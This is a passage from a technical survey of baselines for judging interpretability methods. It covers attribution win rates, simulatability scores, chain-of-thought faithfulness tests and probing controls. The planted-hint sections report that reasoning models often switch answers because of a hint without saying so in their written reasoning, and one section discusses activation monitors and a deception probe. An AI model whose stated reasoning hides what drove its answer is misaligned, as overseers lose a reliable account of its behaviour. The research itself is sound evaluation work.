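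They then ran the deletion test on a trained image network, with more than 15 attribution methods and 11 replacement values. The ranking of the methods changed greatly with the replacement value. Rankings from the insertion test were more stable, but for a bad reason, since a method's score depended mostly on how quickly it restored an image similar to the training data. The test starts from an image containing only the replacement value, and about 80% of the score came from images far from anything in the training data.

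None of the replacement values that Picard and colleagues tried both removed the information and kept the image familiar to the network. Most images that consisted entirely of a replacement value still led the network to name some class confidently. Filling the gap with a generative model can restore the information that was meant to be removed. If a network recognizes huskies by the snow behind them, the generator will replace the snow with more snow. Picard and colleagues instead compute an image that produces activations of zero just before the network's last layer. This image was a better compromise than the other replacements, but a separate one must be computed for each network.

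A random baseline helps here only if the features it selects are replaced in the same way as those selected by the real explanation. Even then, a method can beat random choices with one replacement value and lose to them with another.

### "Gorgeous" and "seductive"

Basu and Chakraborty tested how often this happens with language models. Their framework, ICE, repeats each comparison with random sets of words under more than one way of removing text. It keeps the top-rated fifth of the tokens, removes the rest and measures how much of the prediction survives:

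(s(kept) − s(empty)) / (s(full) − s(empty))

Here, s is the model's score for its original answer when given only the kept tokens, an empty text or the full text. The test then repeats the calculation with 50 random token sets of the same size to get a win rate.

In Basu and Chakraborty's example, a model gave "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive score of 0.78 and an empty text 0.50. Attention sets how much each token in a language model draws on the others, and the attribution method treats the tokens that receive the most attention as the most important. It picked "gorgeous" and "seductive". When Basu and Chakraborty deleted all the other words, the score was 0.72, so the pair kept 0.22 of the original 0.28 difference from the empty text, or 79%. The pair beat 46 of 50 random sets, a win rate of 92%.

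The second way of removing text, retrieval infill, replaces the other words with words from other examples, excluding words that give away the label. The input became "gorgeous a seductive an", its score was 0.61, and only 39% of the prediction remained. The win rate fell to 68%. Basu and Chakraborty call this result "weakly faithful", although by their own thresholds anything above 60% is faithful.

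The example also shows that ties lower win rates on very short texts. Five words form only ten pairs, so a randomly drawn pair will be the one being tested about 10% of the time. Such a tie doesn't count as a win, so even the best pair would win only about 90% of the time on average, and a randomly chosen pair would average 45% rather than 50%. The 92% is therefore about as high as the score can go. This hardly matters in longer texts, since there are 4,845 ways to choose four words from twenty.

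On the same sentence, a gradient-based attribution method picked "a" and beat none of the random sets. In all four such cases that Basu and Chakraborty examined, the method picked an uninformative word, such as "a" or "uses", and its win rate was 0% under both ways of removing text.

### Win rates for seven language models

The main experiment covers seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, including versions of GPT-2, Llama, Qwen and Mistral. The four English datasets contain single sentences from film reviews, whole film reviews, sentence pairs where the model must judge whether one follows from the other, and news items to sort by topic. With two attribution methods, this gives 56 settings for each way of removing text, with 500 examples per setting.

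The table sorts the 56 settings under deletion by their average win rate.

| Win rate under deletion | Attention | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Above 60% | 16 | 7 |
| 50% to 60% | 8 | 7 |
| 45% to 50% | 3 | 6 |
| Below 45% | 1 | 8 |

Attention beat random sets more often than not in 24 of 28 settings, and the gradient did so in 14 of 28. Basu and Chakraborty call the other 18 settings "anti-faithful", meaning that the explanation is worse than a random one. That is too strong for some of them, since nine have win rates between 45% and 50%. If a method picked tokens at random, its average win rate over 500 examples would usually fall between about 47.5% and 52.5%, and four of the 18 are within that range. The paper's own confidence intervals are wider. For a win rate of 34.2% on German texts, the interval extends 5.5 points either way. With an interval that wide, none of the nine is clearly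 below 50%.

The other nine, between 29.5% and 44.2%, are harder to attribute to chance. The lowest is for the gradient with GPT-2 on sentence pairs. This result may be weak evidence about explanations of competent models, because GPT-2 answered only 31% to 34% of these questions correctly in a separate test of different prompts, which is what guessing among three answers would give.

Small changes to the prompt also had large effects. On film-review sentences, GPT-2's attention win rate ranged from 43.4% to 72.7% across five wordings of the same task. A win rate therefore applies to a specific combination of model, prompt, data and removal method, and may not hold if any of these changes.

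The same caution applies to the results in six other languages. Basu and Chakraborty's most extreme example of an explanation that is worse than random is the lowest attention win rate under deletion, 15.8% for GPT-2 on French reviews. But when they varied the share of tokens kept, they reported 49.0% for GPT-2 in French at the same share, one fifth, which makes the 15.8% one of their least certain results.

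### When the removal method changes the verdict

Basu and Chakraborty count a win rate of at least 55% as positive evidence. Switching from deletion to infill moved 5 of the 28 attention settings across this threshold:

| Model and data | Deletion | Infill |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, sentence pairs | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.1, whole reviews | 52.5% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek, review sentences | 62.2% | 53.9% |
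| GPT-2, review sentences | 60.6% | 52.4% |
| LFM2, news topics | 57.0% | 51.1% |

Three of these changes are between 6 and 8 points and count only because the scores were near the threshold. The win rate moved by more than 10 points in only four of the 28 settings, all involving a Llama model, so the paper's headline gap of 44 points, though real, is unusual.

The choice between deletion and infill can reverse a comparison between methods. For Llama 3.2 on sentence pairs, attention beat random attributions slightly more often than the gradient did under deletion (86.4% against 83.7%). Under infill, the gradient stayed at 83.4% while attention fell below 50%, a problem that testing with deletion alone would have missed.

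Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting at least two removal methods and treating a disagreement as uncertainty about the explanation. This is sensible only if both methods suit the model. When they removed words from GPT-2's input by replacing them with a marker for unknown words, the attention win rate on review sentences fell from 59.8% to 12.9%. GPT-2 never learned to treat the marker as a gap, so they left this method out of the main experiment.

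### Why most significance rates are zero

For BERT, Basu and Chakraborty also report the share of examples on which an attribution beats random sets by a statistically significant margin. They tested four attribution methods on five datasets, and the share was 0% in 17 of the 20 combinations.

The reported share of examples on which an attribution beats random ones depends heavily on the number of random draws. Basu and Chakraborty used 100 random sets per example, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.0099. Their stated procedure applies the Benjamini-Hochberg correction across the examples at a level of 0.10. With 500 examples ranked from smallest p-value to largest, the correction's threshold first reaches 0.0099 at the 50th, where it is 50 × 0.10/500, or 0.01. If an attribution beat all 100 random sets on 49 examples, the reported share would still be 0%, although a random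 attribution would do so on only about five.

The results fit this calculation. No share can lie between 0% and 10%, and the three shares above zero are 11.4% for LIME on review sentences, 33.2% for attention on whole reviews, and 57.4% for the gradient on whole reviews. A zero in this table therefore means "fewer than 50 of 500 examples", and some of the 17 combinations may include dozens of examples where the attribution did very well. With 4,999 random sets per example, a single example could pass.

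### Reasoning steps

Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The same tests can check whether the answer depends on particular steps by removing sentences from the reasoning and asking the model to answer again. Basu and Chakraborty did this for ten commercial and open models on six tasks and measured both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, for a total of 120 settings. For each setting, they compared ERASER's verdict, which was positive if the raw score was above 0.5, with ICE's, which was positive if the win rate was above 55%.

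The verdicts from the raw score and the win rate differed in 53 of the 120 settings (44%), and in 49 of those 53 the raw score was positive while the win rate was not. The paper describes the 44% as disagreement on comprehensiveness, but only 60 settings measure comprehensiveness, so the count must include both metrics.

For Llama-70B on a set of common-sense questions, comprehensiveness was nearly perfect at 0.95, but the win rate was 19%, so removing random steps usually did more damage than removing the steps rated important. When the two measures disagreed, raw scores were typically between 0.65 and 0.99.

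The number 49 depends on the cutoff of 0.5, which Basu and Chakraborty chose for this comparison. If removing random steps already scores 0.9, almost any explanation will pass. A higher cutoff would produce fewer disagreements, but the right cutoff would vary by setting because it depends on how much damage random removal does.

### Other comparisons from 2026

Attributions did better in several smaller studies. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) scores deletion and insertion as the gap between the attribution's order and a random order. Across 30 sales series, the attributions clearly beat random order on both tests. The series were drawn at random from about 175,000; hand-picked ones might have been easier to explain.

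*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) compares five attribution methods with a random ranking of words on 100 examples. LIME, KernelSHAP and a variant called S1-SHAP all beat the random ranking on comprehensiveness, sufficiency and deletion. Replacing words with a mask marker instead of deleting them lowered S1-SHAP's comprehensiveness from 0.664 to 0.598, but all three methods still beat the random ranking.

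The chance value of a combined score may not be zero. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) measures how much of a model's output survives when the prompt contains only the selected sentences, and subtracts how much survives without them. Random selections had negative scores. This is expected when a selection contains less than half of the sentences, since the larger part of the text usually preserves more of the output. A method that scores zero may therefore already be better than chance.

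Networks with random weights are another possible baseline for these metrics. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) studies networks that plan delivery routes. Disturbing the stop with the highest attribution changed the network's next decision about half the time. For one architecture, this happened only about 1.7 times as often with trained weights as with random ones, so more than half of the apparent effect was present before training. For the other architectures, the ratio was about 3.5 or higher. Testing only trained networks would not have revealed this difference. Three attribution methods also had almost identical scores, although they highlighted different kinds of information.

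Attributions can also predict the size of an effect without predicting its direction. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tests whether attributions to 116 sparse-autoencoder latents predict the effects of changing those latents' activity. For a linear classifier, SHAP's values had a correlation of 0.26 with the size of the effect, which was significant after correction for multiple tests, and −0.05 with its direction. Across all methods, 4 of 8 tests for the linear classifier and 2 of 7 for a small neural network remained significant after correction.

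### Shuffled feature-effect curves

Researchers often explain a model of tabular data, such as patient records, with one curve per feature. For age, a partial dependence plot (PDP) shows the model's average prediction if every patient were 40, then 41, and so on. Accumulated local effects (ALE) add up the effects of small changes in age, using only patients near each age. This avoids unrealistic combinations, such as a 20-year-old with the other characteristics of a 90-year-old.

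Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, test such curves by using them to predict. For a new patient, they read each feature's effect from its curve, add up the effects and compare the total with the model's prediction. SHAP and LIME explain one patient at a time, so Selbæk and Hammer first average each method's values over patients with similar feature values to obtain curves.

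The score is R², which is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for always predicting the model's average output, and negative for anything worse. The permuted null shuffles the heights of each curve along its length, so the effect of being 40 may end up at age 75. This keeps the size of the effects and breaks only their link to the feature's values. The noise null replaces each curve with random values of similar spread. The scores are averages over 13 datasets and four types of model.

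| Method | Real curves | Permuted | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | −0.416 | −0.380 |
| ALE | 0.713 | −0.741 | −0.693 |
| PDP | 0.702 | −0.654 | −0.617 |
| LIME | 0.540 | −0.218 | −0.196 |

All four methods clearly beat both nulls. But the size of the gap doesn't reliably indicate quality, because the nulls keep the height of each method's curves. LIME's curves are flatter than the others, so shuffling them produces smaller errors and a less negative score. The permuted null is also easy to beat, since even a constant prediction scores 0.

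A harder baseline uses no explanation. Selbæk and Hammer averaged the model's predictions over patients with similar values of a feature and used the result as that feature's curve. Adding up these curves would count the same effects several times, so for this comparison they fitted a weight to each curve and did the same for the real explanations. The baseline scored 0.781, against 0.823 for SHAP, 0.806 for ALE and 0.805 for PDP. ALE's lead was not significant at the 0.05 level (p = 0.08). Rescaled against this baseline, SHAP scores 0.19 and the other two about 0.11.

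Selbæk and Hammer conclude that every explanation method beats the baseline, but they didn't include LIME in this comparison. Elsewhere in the paper, LIME with fitted weights scores 0.762, below the baseline.

They also used damaged curves to test the metrics themselves. A metric that measures faithfulness should score the real explanation higher than the permuted one, while a metric insensitive to the difference would do so half the time.

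| Metric | Prefers real to permuted |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 99.8% |
| R² of the rebuilt predictions | 99.5% |
| Max-sensitivity | 95.6% |
| Infidelity | 34.7% |
| Sparseness | 29.1% |
| Complexity | 28.3% |

Infidelity measures how badly an explanation predicts the effect of small random changes to the input. When Selbæk and Hammer added strong noise to the curves, the real curves scored better than the noisy ones 96.2% of the time, but permuted curves usually scored better than real ones. They suggest that infidelity depends mostly on the size of the attributions, which permuting preserves.

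Complexity and sparseness measure whether an explanation concentrates on a few features. Damaging the curves tends to exaggerate some features at the expense of others, so the explanation looks simpler and gets a better score.

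## How much can an explanation in words score without describing the model?

Researchers test written explanations much as Selbæk and Hammer tested feature curves, by how well they predict a model's output. A reader, called the simulator, sees a question and the model's explanation, and guesses which answer the model gave. The share of correct guesses measures the explanation's simulatability. The simulator is often another language model, because human readers are slow and expensive.

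An explanation can score highly without being good. The simulator might guess the model's answer from the question alone, or the explanation might give the answer away. For example, "It must be Paris, since the other cities are wrong" reveals the model's answer but not how the model reached it.

### Explanations that give away the answer

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a correction for both problems. Their simulator guesses three times: from the question and the explanation together, from the question alone, and from the explanation alone. If the explanation alone is enough for a correct guess, the example counts as leaking. Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) is

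LAS = (LAS₀ + LAS₁)/2

where LAS₁ is the accuracy gained by adding the explanation to the question in leaking examples, and LAS₀ is the same gain in the others. An invented case with 100 examples shows what the adjustment does:

| | Correct from question alone | Correct with explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 leaking examples | 72 (90%) | 80 (100%) | +10 points |
| 20 other examples | 12 (60%) | 8 (40%) | −20 points |
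| All 100 | 84 (84%) | 88 (88%) | +4 points |

The explanations seem to help a little, but LAS is (10 − 20)/2 = −5 because those that didn't give the answer away made the simulator less accurate.

Hase and colleagues tested explanations on SNLI, where a model judges how two sentences are related, and on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions. LAS is in percentage points.

| Source of the explanations | SNLI accuracy | SNLI LAS | CommonsenseQA accuracy | CommonsenseQA LAS |
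|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.36% | 4.31 | 90.11% | 14.73 |
| Network that explains without seeing its answer | 93.72% | −15.83 | 81.05% | −7.07 |
| Network that explains its chosen answer | 99.97% | 4.34 | 92.31% | −1.31 |
| Network that argues for every option, then chooses | 99.84% | 6.74 | 88.53% | 10.32 |

On CommonsenseQA, the network that explained its chosen answer scored higher than people on raw accuracy but much lower on LAS. This is probably because the simulator was the same type of network, which made the network's answers easier to guess from the question alone. More leakage can't be the main reason, since about 85% of the explanations leaked in both cases.

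The adjustment has two weaknesses. With three answer options, a simulator that learns nothing from an explanation guesses correctly about a third of the time, so many uninformative explanations count as leaking. LAS also gives the leaking and nonleaking groups equal weight, regardless of size. About 97% of the human explanations for SNLI leaked, so the other 3% determined half of the score.

Asking people to rate the explanations doesn't solve the problem. In a separate test, the best predictor of crowd workers' ratings was whether the explanation alone gave away the answer, and LAS was unrelated to the ratings.

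### Asking about a different question

Newer tests reduce leakage by asking the simulator about a changed input. If a model approved a loan for a 40-year-old, an explanation that repeats "approved" doesn't reveal what the model would decide for a 20-year-old. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the simulator first guesses from the original question, the model's answer to it and the new question, then guesses again with the explanation added. The first guess is the null, so an explanation that only repeats the original answer gets no credit.

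Results from such tests conflict. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of their own answers helped predict their behaviour for every model evaluated. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that explanations from two Qwen models helped none of the five simulators that read them. Training the models to give better explanations helped weak simulators but hurt strong ones, because the new explanations contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong. The paper suggests that the two studies may disagree because they used different tasks. A gain measured with one weak simulator is weak evidence that a stronger reader would benefit.

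### Reasoning that leaves the answer unchanged

Basu and Chakraborty removed individual steps from a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. An older measure, from Anthropic's *Measuring faithfulness in chain of thought reasoning* (2023), removes the whole chain. Tamera Lanham and colleagues counted how often a model gives the same answer with and without its reasoning. If the answer stays the same, they argue, the model may have chosen it regardless of the reasoning and written the reasoning to fit. By this measure, larger models were less faithful on most tasks.

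Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, point out that a model which always picks option A also gives the same answer every time. Their correction is

U_norm = U/N

where U is the share of questions on which the answer stays the same when the model reasons first. N is the share on which the model picks the same letter after the options are shuffled, without reasoning either time. If U and N are both 0.80, the corrected score is 1, which means that reasoning changes the letter exactly as often as shuffling does. If N is only 0.32, the score is 2.5, and the model counts as less faithful.

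Bentham and colleagues tested three families of open models on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. The weakest models had looked unfaithful mainly because they preferred certain letters. In the Llama 2 family, larger models still looked less faithful after the correction for this preference. But accuracy could account for most of the variation in the corrected score (R² = 0.740) and very little in the raw score (R² = 0.025). Bentham and colleagues doubt that a score so closely tied to accuracy measures faithfulness, since a model's reasoning doesn't become less honest just because the model is right more often.

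However, the correction itself can produce this correlation. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of four-option questions, picks A on the rest, and its reasoning never changes its answer. Then U = 1 for any k. When the options are shuffled, a known answer keeps its letter a quarter of the time, so N = 1 − 0.75k. The corrected score is 1 if the model knows none of the answers, 1.6 if it knows half and 4 if it knows all of them, even though the reasoning has no effect on the answers in any of these cases.

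The R² of 0.740 is therefore weaker evidence against the original measure than it seems. The point about letter preferences is stronger. Bentham and colleagues also suggest that capable models may have learned the reasoning steps in training and no longer need to write them out. If so, an unchanged answer would not prove that the written steps are wrong.

Lanham and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply. Their paper does describe its tests as ways to rule out particular kinds of unfaithfulness, "not meant to be conclusive evidence" that a chain of thought is faithful. But the criticism is about bad results, which this caveat covers less well than good ones.

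Accuracy also works as a trivial baseline on a benchmark where people have marked which chains of thought are unfaithful. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, scored detectors by how often they rank an unfaithful chain above a faithful one, so chance is 0.5. Flagging every wrong answer scored 0.696, and no purpose-built metric scored higher. Only a language model prompted to judge the chains did better, at 0.782. Among wrong answers alone, where the baseline flags every chain, the judge scored 0.679 and no purpose-built metric was detectably better than chance.

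### Planted hints

Another test adds a hint to the question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, researchers check whether its reasoning mentions using the hint. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic made this test prominent in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), which reported that the reasoning mentioned using the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

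Models also switch answers by chance, and a model shouldn't admit to a hint that had no effect on it. The correction by Chen and colleagues assumes that chance switches are equally likely to land on any of the other options. Switches to options that are neither the original answer nor the hinted one then reveal how common chance switches are. The share of switches to the hinted option that the hint actually caused is

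α = 1 − q/((n − 2)p)

where n is the number of options, p is the share of questions on which the model switches to the hinted option, and q is the share on which it switches to any other option. The corrected admission rate is the raw rate divided by α.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-option questions. With the hint, it switches to the hinted option on 300 questions and to one of the other two options on 120, an average of 60 per option. About 60 of the 300 switches are therefore due to chance, so α, the share due to the hint, is 0.8. If the model mentions using the hint in 150 of the 300 cases, its raw faithfulness rate is 150/300, or 50%, and its corrected rate is 150/240, or 62.5%. This correction raises the score, whereas most corrections for chance lower it.

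The assumption fails when the hint is correct. A model that got a question wrong often gets it right on a second try, so chance switches favour the correct option. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work on*, a 2026 replication by Redwood Research with thirty models, measured this by asking the questions again without hints. Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected itself about 15% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 about 31%.

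All thirty models seemed less faithful when they followed correct hints than when they followed incorrect ones, with a median gap of 34 points. Dropping every question that a model could get right without a hint shrank the gap to 19 points. Part of the apparent unfaithfulness therefore came from models solving the problem themselves, but a gap remained for every model.

*CRoS* (2026) avoids most chance switches by using only incorrect hints, on open-ended questions that the model first answered correctly. Because the questions are open-ended, the model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer.

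*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) also used incorrect hints, with 12 open models, but did not correct for chance. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints 74.8% of the time, compared with 39% in the original study. Correcting for chance would only raise the 74.8%, so the missing correction can't explain the difference. Young's hints were more explicit, and the measured rate also depends on the judge. For hints that cite a professor, the acknowledgment rate was 53.9% under one method of classifying the reasoning and 97.3% under another. In the Redwood replication, DeepSeek-R1's rate was close to the original 39% with an older judge model and much higher with a newer one on the same transcripts.

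Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a chain of thought that leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. They sampled many chains per question and measured how often at least one of k chains mentioned the hint. For the small model Gemma 3 4B, this share rose to almost 90% with 16 chains when the hint came from a professor. They take the rise as a sign that the model's reasoning is often just incomplete.

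But the best of 16 attempts needs its own baseline. If every chain had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would mention it 89% of the time. A user who read only one chain would still see no mention of the hint in 87% of cases. Zaman and Srivastava respond to a version of this objection by noting that the share hardly rose for two other kinds of hint. That would also happen if the models almost never mentioned those hints in a single chain.

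They also ran a test that doesn't depend on repeated sampling. When they substituted three dots for chains of thought that didn't mention the hint, the model's answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings, so those chains did affect the answer.

### Does a description of activations add anything to the text?

Some systems use a language model, called a verbalizer, to describe another model's activations in words. The verbalizer is usually a copy of the model it describes. Patchscopes inserts a single token's activation into the verbalizer as the verbalizer completes a sentence. LIT inserts the activations of all tokens and trains the verbalizer to answer questions about them. The activations are useful here only if they reveal more than the input text, which anyone can read.

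*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with an input-only baseline, in which the same language model received the text and the question but no activations. The questions came from earlier evaluations of verbalizers and were about simple facts, such as the currency of a country named in the text. The table gives the average accuracy over six kinds of question.

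| What answers the question | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT, from activations | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes, from one activation | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Ordinary model, from the text | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Patchscopes scored lowest even though it produced one output per layer and was counted correct if any of them contained the answer. LIT beat the text baseline on some kinds of question, such as which sport an athlete plays (0.84 against 0.76 with Llama), but not on average.

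Li and colleagues then trained a model to reconstruct the input text from Llama's activations, and gave an ordinary Llama only the reconstruction. That Llama's accuracy also averaged 0.64. LIT could therefore get its score by recovering the text, so the benchmark can't show that LIT does anything more, though this result doesn't prove that LIT works that way.

A harder test needs facts that the described model has learned and the verbalizer hasn't. Li and colleagues wrote biographies of invented people and trained the described model on them. LIT named the right country 72% of the time when people's countries fit their names, but only 3% of the time after the researchers shuffled the countries and other details among the people. With made-up names and details, it scored zero on every question. Patchscopes still got 24% of favourite sports right after the shuffle, which Li and colleagues attribute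 to luck, because there are few common sports and Patchscopes gets many tries.

They also trained the verbalizer itself on biographies from the made-up world. LIT then averaged 0.24 over six attributes when the described model also had information about this world, and 0.27 when it didn't. Patchscopes averaged 0.35 and 0.37 in the same two cases. A faithful description of a model with no information about these people would score close to zero, so the verbalizers' answers probably drew on their own training data.

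However, a linear probe trained directly on the activations of the model that knew the made-up world averaged only 0.25, and guessing accounts for some of that because each attribute had at most ten possible values. The activations may therefore have held little of this information in a form that any method could read. Li and colleagues tested only models with about 8 billion parameters, and they still consider verbalization promising. The LIT and Patchscopes teams do not appear to have published a reply.

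### Controls in 2026

In a natural language autoencoder, one model describes an activation in words and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. A good reconstruction shows that the description contains information about the activation, but not that the description is true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev in which the descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, compared with 0.1% by chance. But a description that only quoted the input could also pass this test, and linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. Chalnev concluded that the result mostly confirmed "that the cycle is working, not that the descriptions are good".

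*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* also includes the input-only baseline in its theory. For a monitor that reads activations to outperform one that reads the transcript, the activations must reveal something the input doesn't, such as a secret the model learned in additional training.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) controls for word association in its analogy test. The test combines the activations of three words, for example "France", "Paris" and "Italy", and checks whether the description of the result mentions the fourth, "Rome". Since a description of "Italy" alone could mention "Rome", the study also describes that word's activation by itself and recalculates the score using only analogies where those descriptions never mention the target.

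The outcome depended on the model and on which token supplied the activation. At the final line break of the prompt template, descriptions of Llama 3.3 70B's activations mentioned the target word 87% of the time. It was the only model to pass the controls at late positions like this one. In smaller models, mentions of the target depended partly on the third word, so some of their apparent successes came from ordinary word association.

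## What does a probe find in an untrained network?

Probes, like verbalizers, can score well by recovering the input text from a network's activations. To train a probe, researchers run labelled examples through a network without changing its weights, record the activations at one layer, and fit a small classifier to predict the labels from those activations. They then measure its accuracy on new examples. Because the probe may be relying on recovered text, naming the right part of speech for 97% of words doesn't alone show that the network has learned grammar.

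The network's training is only one possible source of the probe's accuracy. The input may already contain the answer. For example, "the" is nearly always an article, so a probe can label it correctly as long as the activations identify the word. The probe may also have learned the task from its own training, since it is trained on many labelled examples and can memorize which words go with which labels.

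### Random weights

In *What you can cram into a single vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) studied encoders, networks that turn a sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers. They compared encoders they had trained on tasks such as translation with encoders whose weights were random. For each of ten sentence properties, they trained a probe on 100,000 sentences and tested it on 10,000.

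The table gives the accuracy in percent for five of these properties. The encoder is an LSTM, which reads a sentence word by word, here in both directions. The word average is the mean of ready-made word vectors, with no encoder.

| What the probe predicts | Most common answer | Word average | Untrained encoder | Encoder trained on translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 |
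| Intact sentence or swapped clauses | 50.0 | 54.8 | 68.3 | 75.4 |
| Intact sentence or replaced word | 50.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 |
| Sequence of main phrases | 5.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 |
| Which of 1,000 words it contains | 0.5 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 |

For tense, the trained encoder's rescaled score is 0.79 with guessing as the baseline and 0.03 with the untrained encoder as the baseline. Most sentences stick to one tense, so a probe can usually infer the main verb's tense from the other verbs. Even the "untrained" encoders contain this information, because their word vectors come from a model trained on a lot of text and only the parts above those vectors are untrained.

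The result on the replaced-word task is harder to explain. Averaging the word vectors hardly beats guessing, but an encoder with random weights reaches 73.3%, and training doesn't improve on that. Conneau and colleagues suspect that the architecture is responsible, though they don't know how. An untrained convolutional encoder scored only 61.4% on the same task, so each architecture needs its own random baseline.

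Training can also make a property harder for a probe to detect. The probe identified the word in 88.8% of sentences with the untrained encoder and in 58.3% with the translation encoder.

### Giving the probe less data

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, probed networks whose word vectors were also random. The probe had to choose among 45 parts of speech. The trivial baseline gave each word its most frequent tag in the probe's training data.

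| Accuracy (%) with | All training sentences | 10% of them | 1% of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common tag for each word | 89.9 | 88.6 | 81.8 |
| Untrained network, first layer | 93.8 | 90.6 | 74.5 |
| Best trained language model | 97.0 | 96.1 | 94.8 |

With all the data, training the network raised the probe's score by only about 3 points. With 1% of the data, training raised it by 20 points, and the probe on the untrained network scored below the trivial baseline.

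Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe on the untrained network was recognizing a word along with its neighbours and memorizing which tags went with which combinations. To check this, they trained probes to name a neighbouring word from a single activation. These probes were more accurate on the untrained network than on any trained one. Memorizing combinations takes many examples, which would explain why tagging accuracy on the untrained network fell so steeply when the probe had few to train on.

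### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured the probe's own contribution by giving it labels that no network could have learned. Their control task assigns each distinct word a random part of speech, which stays the same wherever the word appears. For example, "love" might always be tagged as an adverb. A probe can learn these tags only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag.

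*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes the control more loosely as assigning random labels to inputs. But each word must keep the same random tag wherever it appears. If every occurrence of "love" got its own random tag, nothing the probe learned in training would help on the test, and even a probe that could memorize a great deal would score at chance.

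Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. For a linear probe on the first layer of the language model ELMo, it is 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units is slightly more accurate on the real tags, but its selectivity is only 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5 points.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
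| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Hewitt and Liang recommend selective probes, meaning ones that do well on the real task and badly on the control. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced accuracy. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes, but it lowered selectivity from 4.5 to 4.1.

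Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorized the words, but not that its accuracy came from memorizing them. In Zhang and Bowman's experiment, on the same collection of newspaper text, giving each word its most common tag was right about 90% of the time. Memorizing single words therefore can't explain 97.3% accuracy, even for a probe that gets 92.8% on the control. The control score can exceed 90% because a word's random tag is the same in every context, while its real tag can vary.

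Selectivity can also change how layers compare. With a linear probe, ELMo's second layer scored 96.6% on the real tags, hardly more than the 96.3% for an untrained layer on top of ELMo's word vectors. But its selectivity was higher, at 31.4 against 20.6. Hewitt and Liang conclude that words are harder to recognize from the second layer, so the probe there must rely on something ELMo learned.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity seemed misleading. Its probe, which prompts the language model, got 74.48% of the random tags right, making it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random tags. Activations contain the identity of the word, and a method that reads activations well will find it.

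The right control depends on what shortcuts the probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's chain of thought will recover the answer. Patching works more often with activations from early in the chain, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels only among activations from the same position. The score is the probability that the probe ranks an activation that recovers the answer above one that does not. All 50 probes score higher than this control. The average lead is 0.284 for the probes on Llama 3.1 8B, and those on Qwen 2.5 7B lead by 0.263.

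The same design would suit a probe for deception. Suppose most of the lies in a dataset come from prompts that tell the model to play a con artist. A probe could then score well by detecting that role. Shuffling the labels "lie" and "truth" among answers to the same prompt would show how much of the score comes from recognizing the prompt.

### Counting bits instead of mistakes

A large probe and a small one can reach the same accuracy, one by memorizing and the other by finding a simple pattern. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, tell these cases apart by measuring how many bits it takes to send the labels to a receiver who has only the activations. If a probe gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for p = 0.5 and 0.15 bits for p = 0.9.

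Bob also needs the probe, and its cost must count too. In the version called online coding, Alice sends a first block of labels without any probe. She and Bob then train identical probes on that block, use them to encode the next block, and retrain on everything sent so far. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probability given by the probe trained on the first i blocks.

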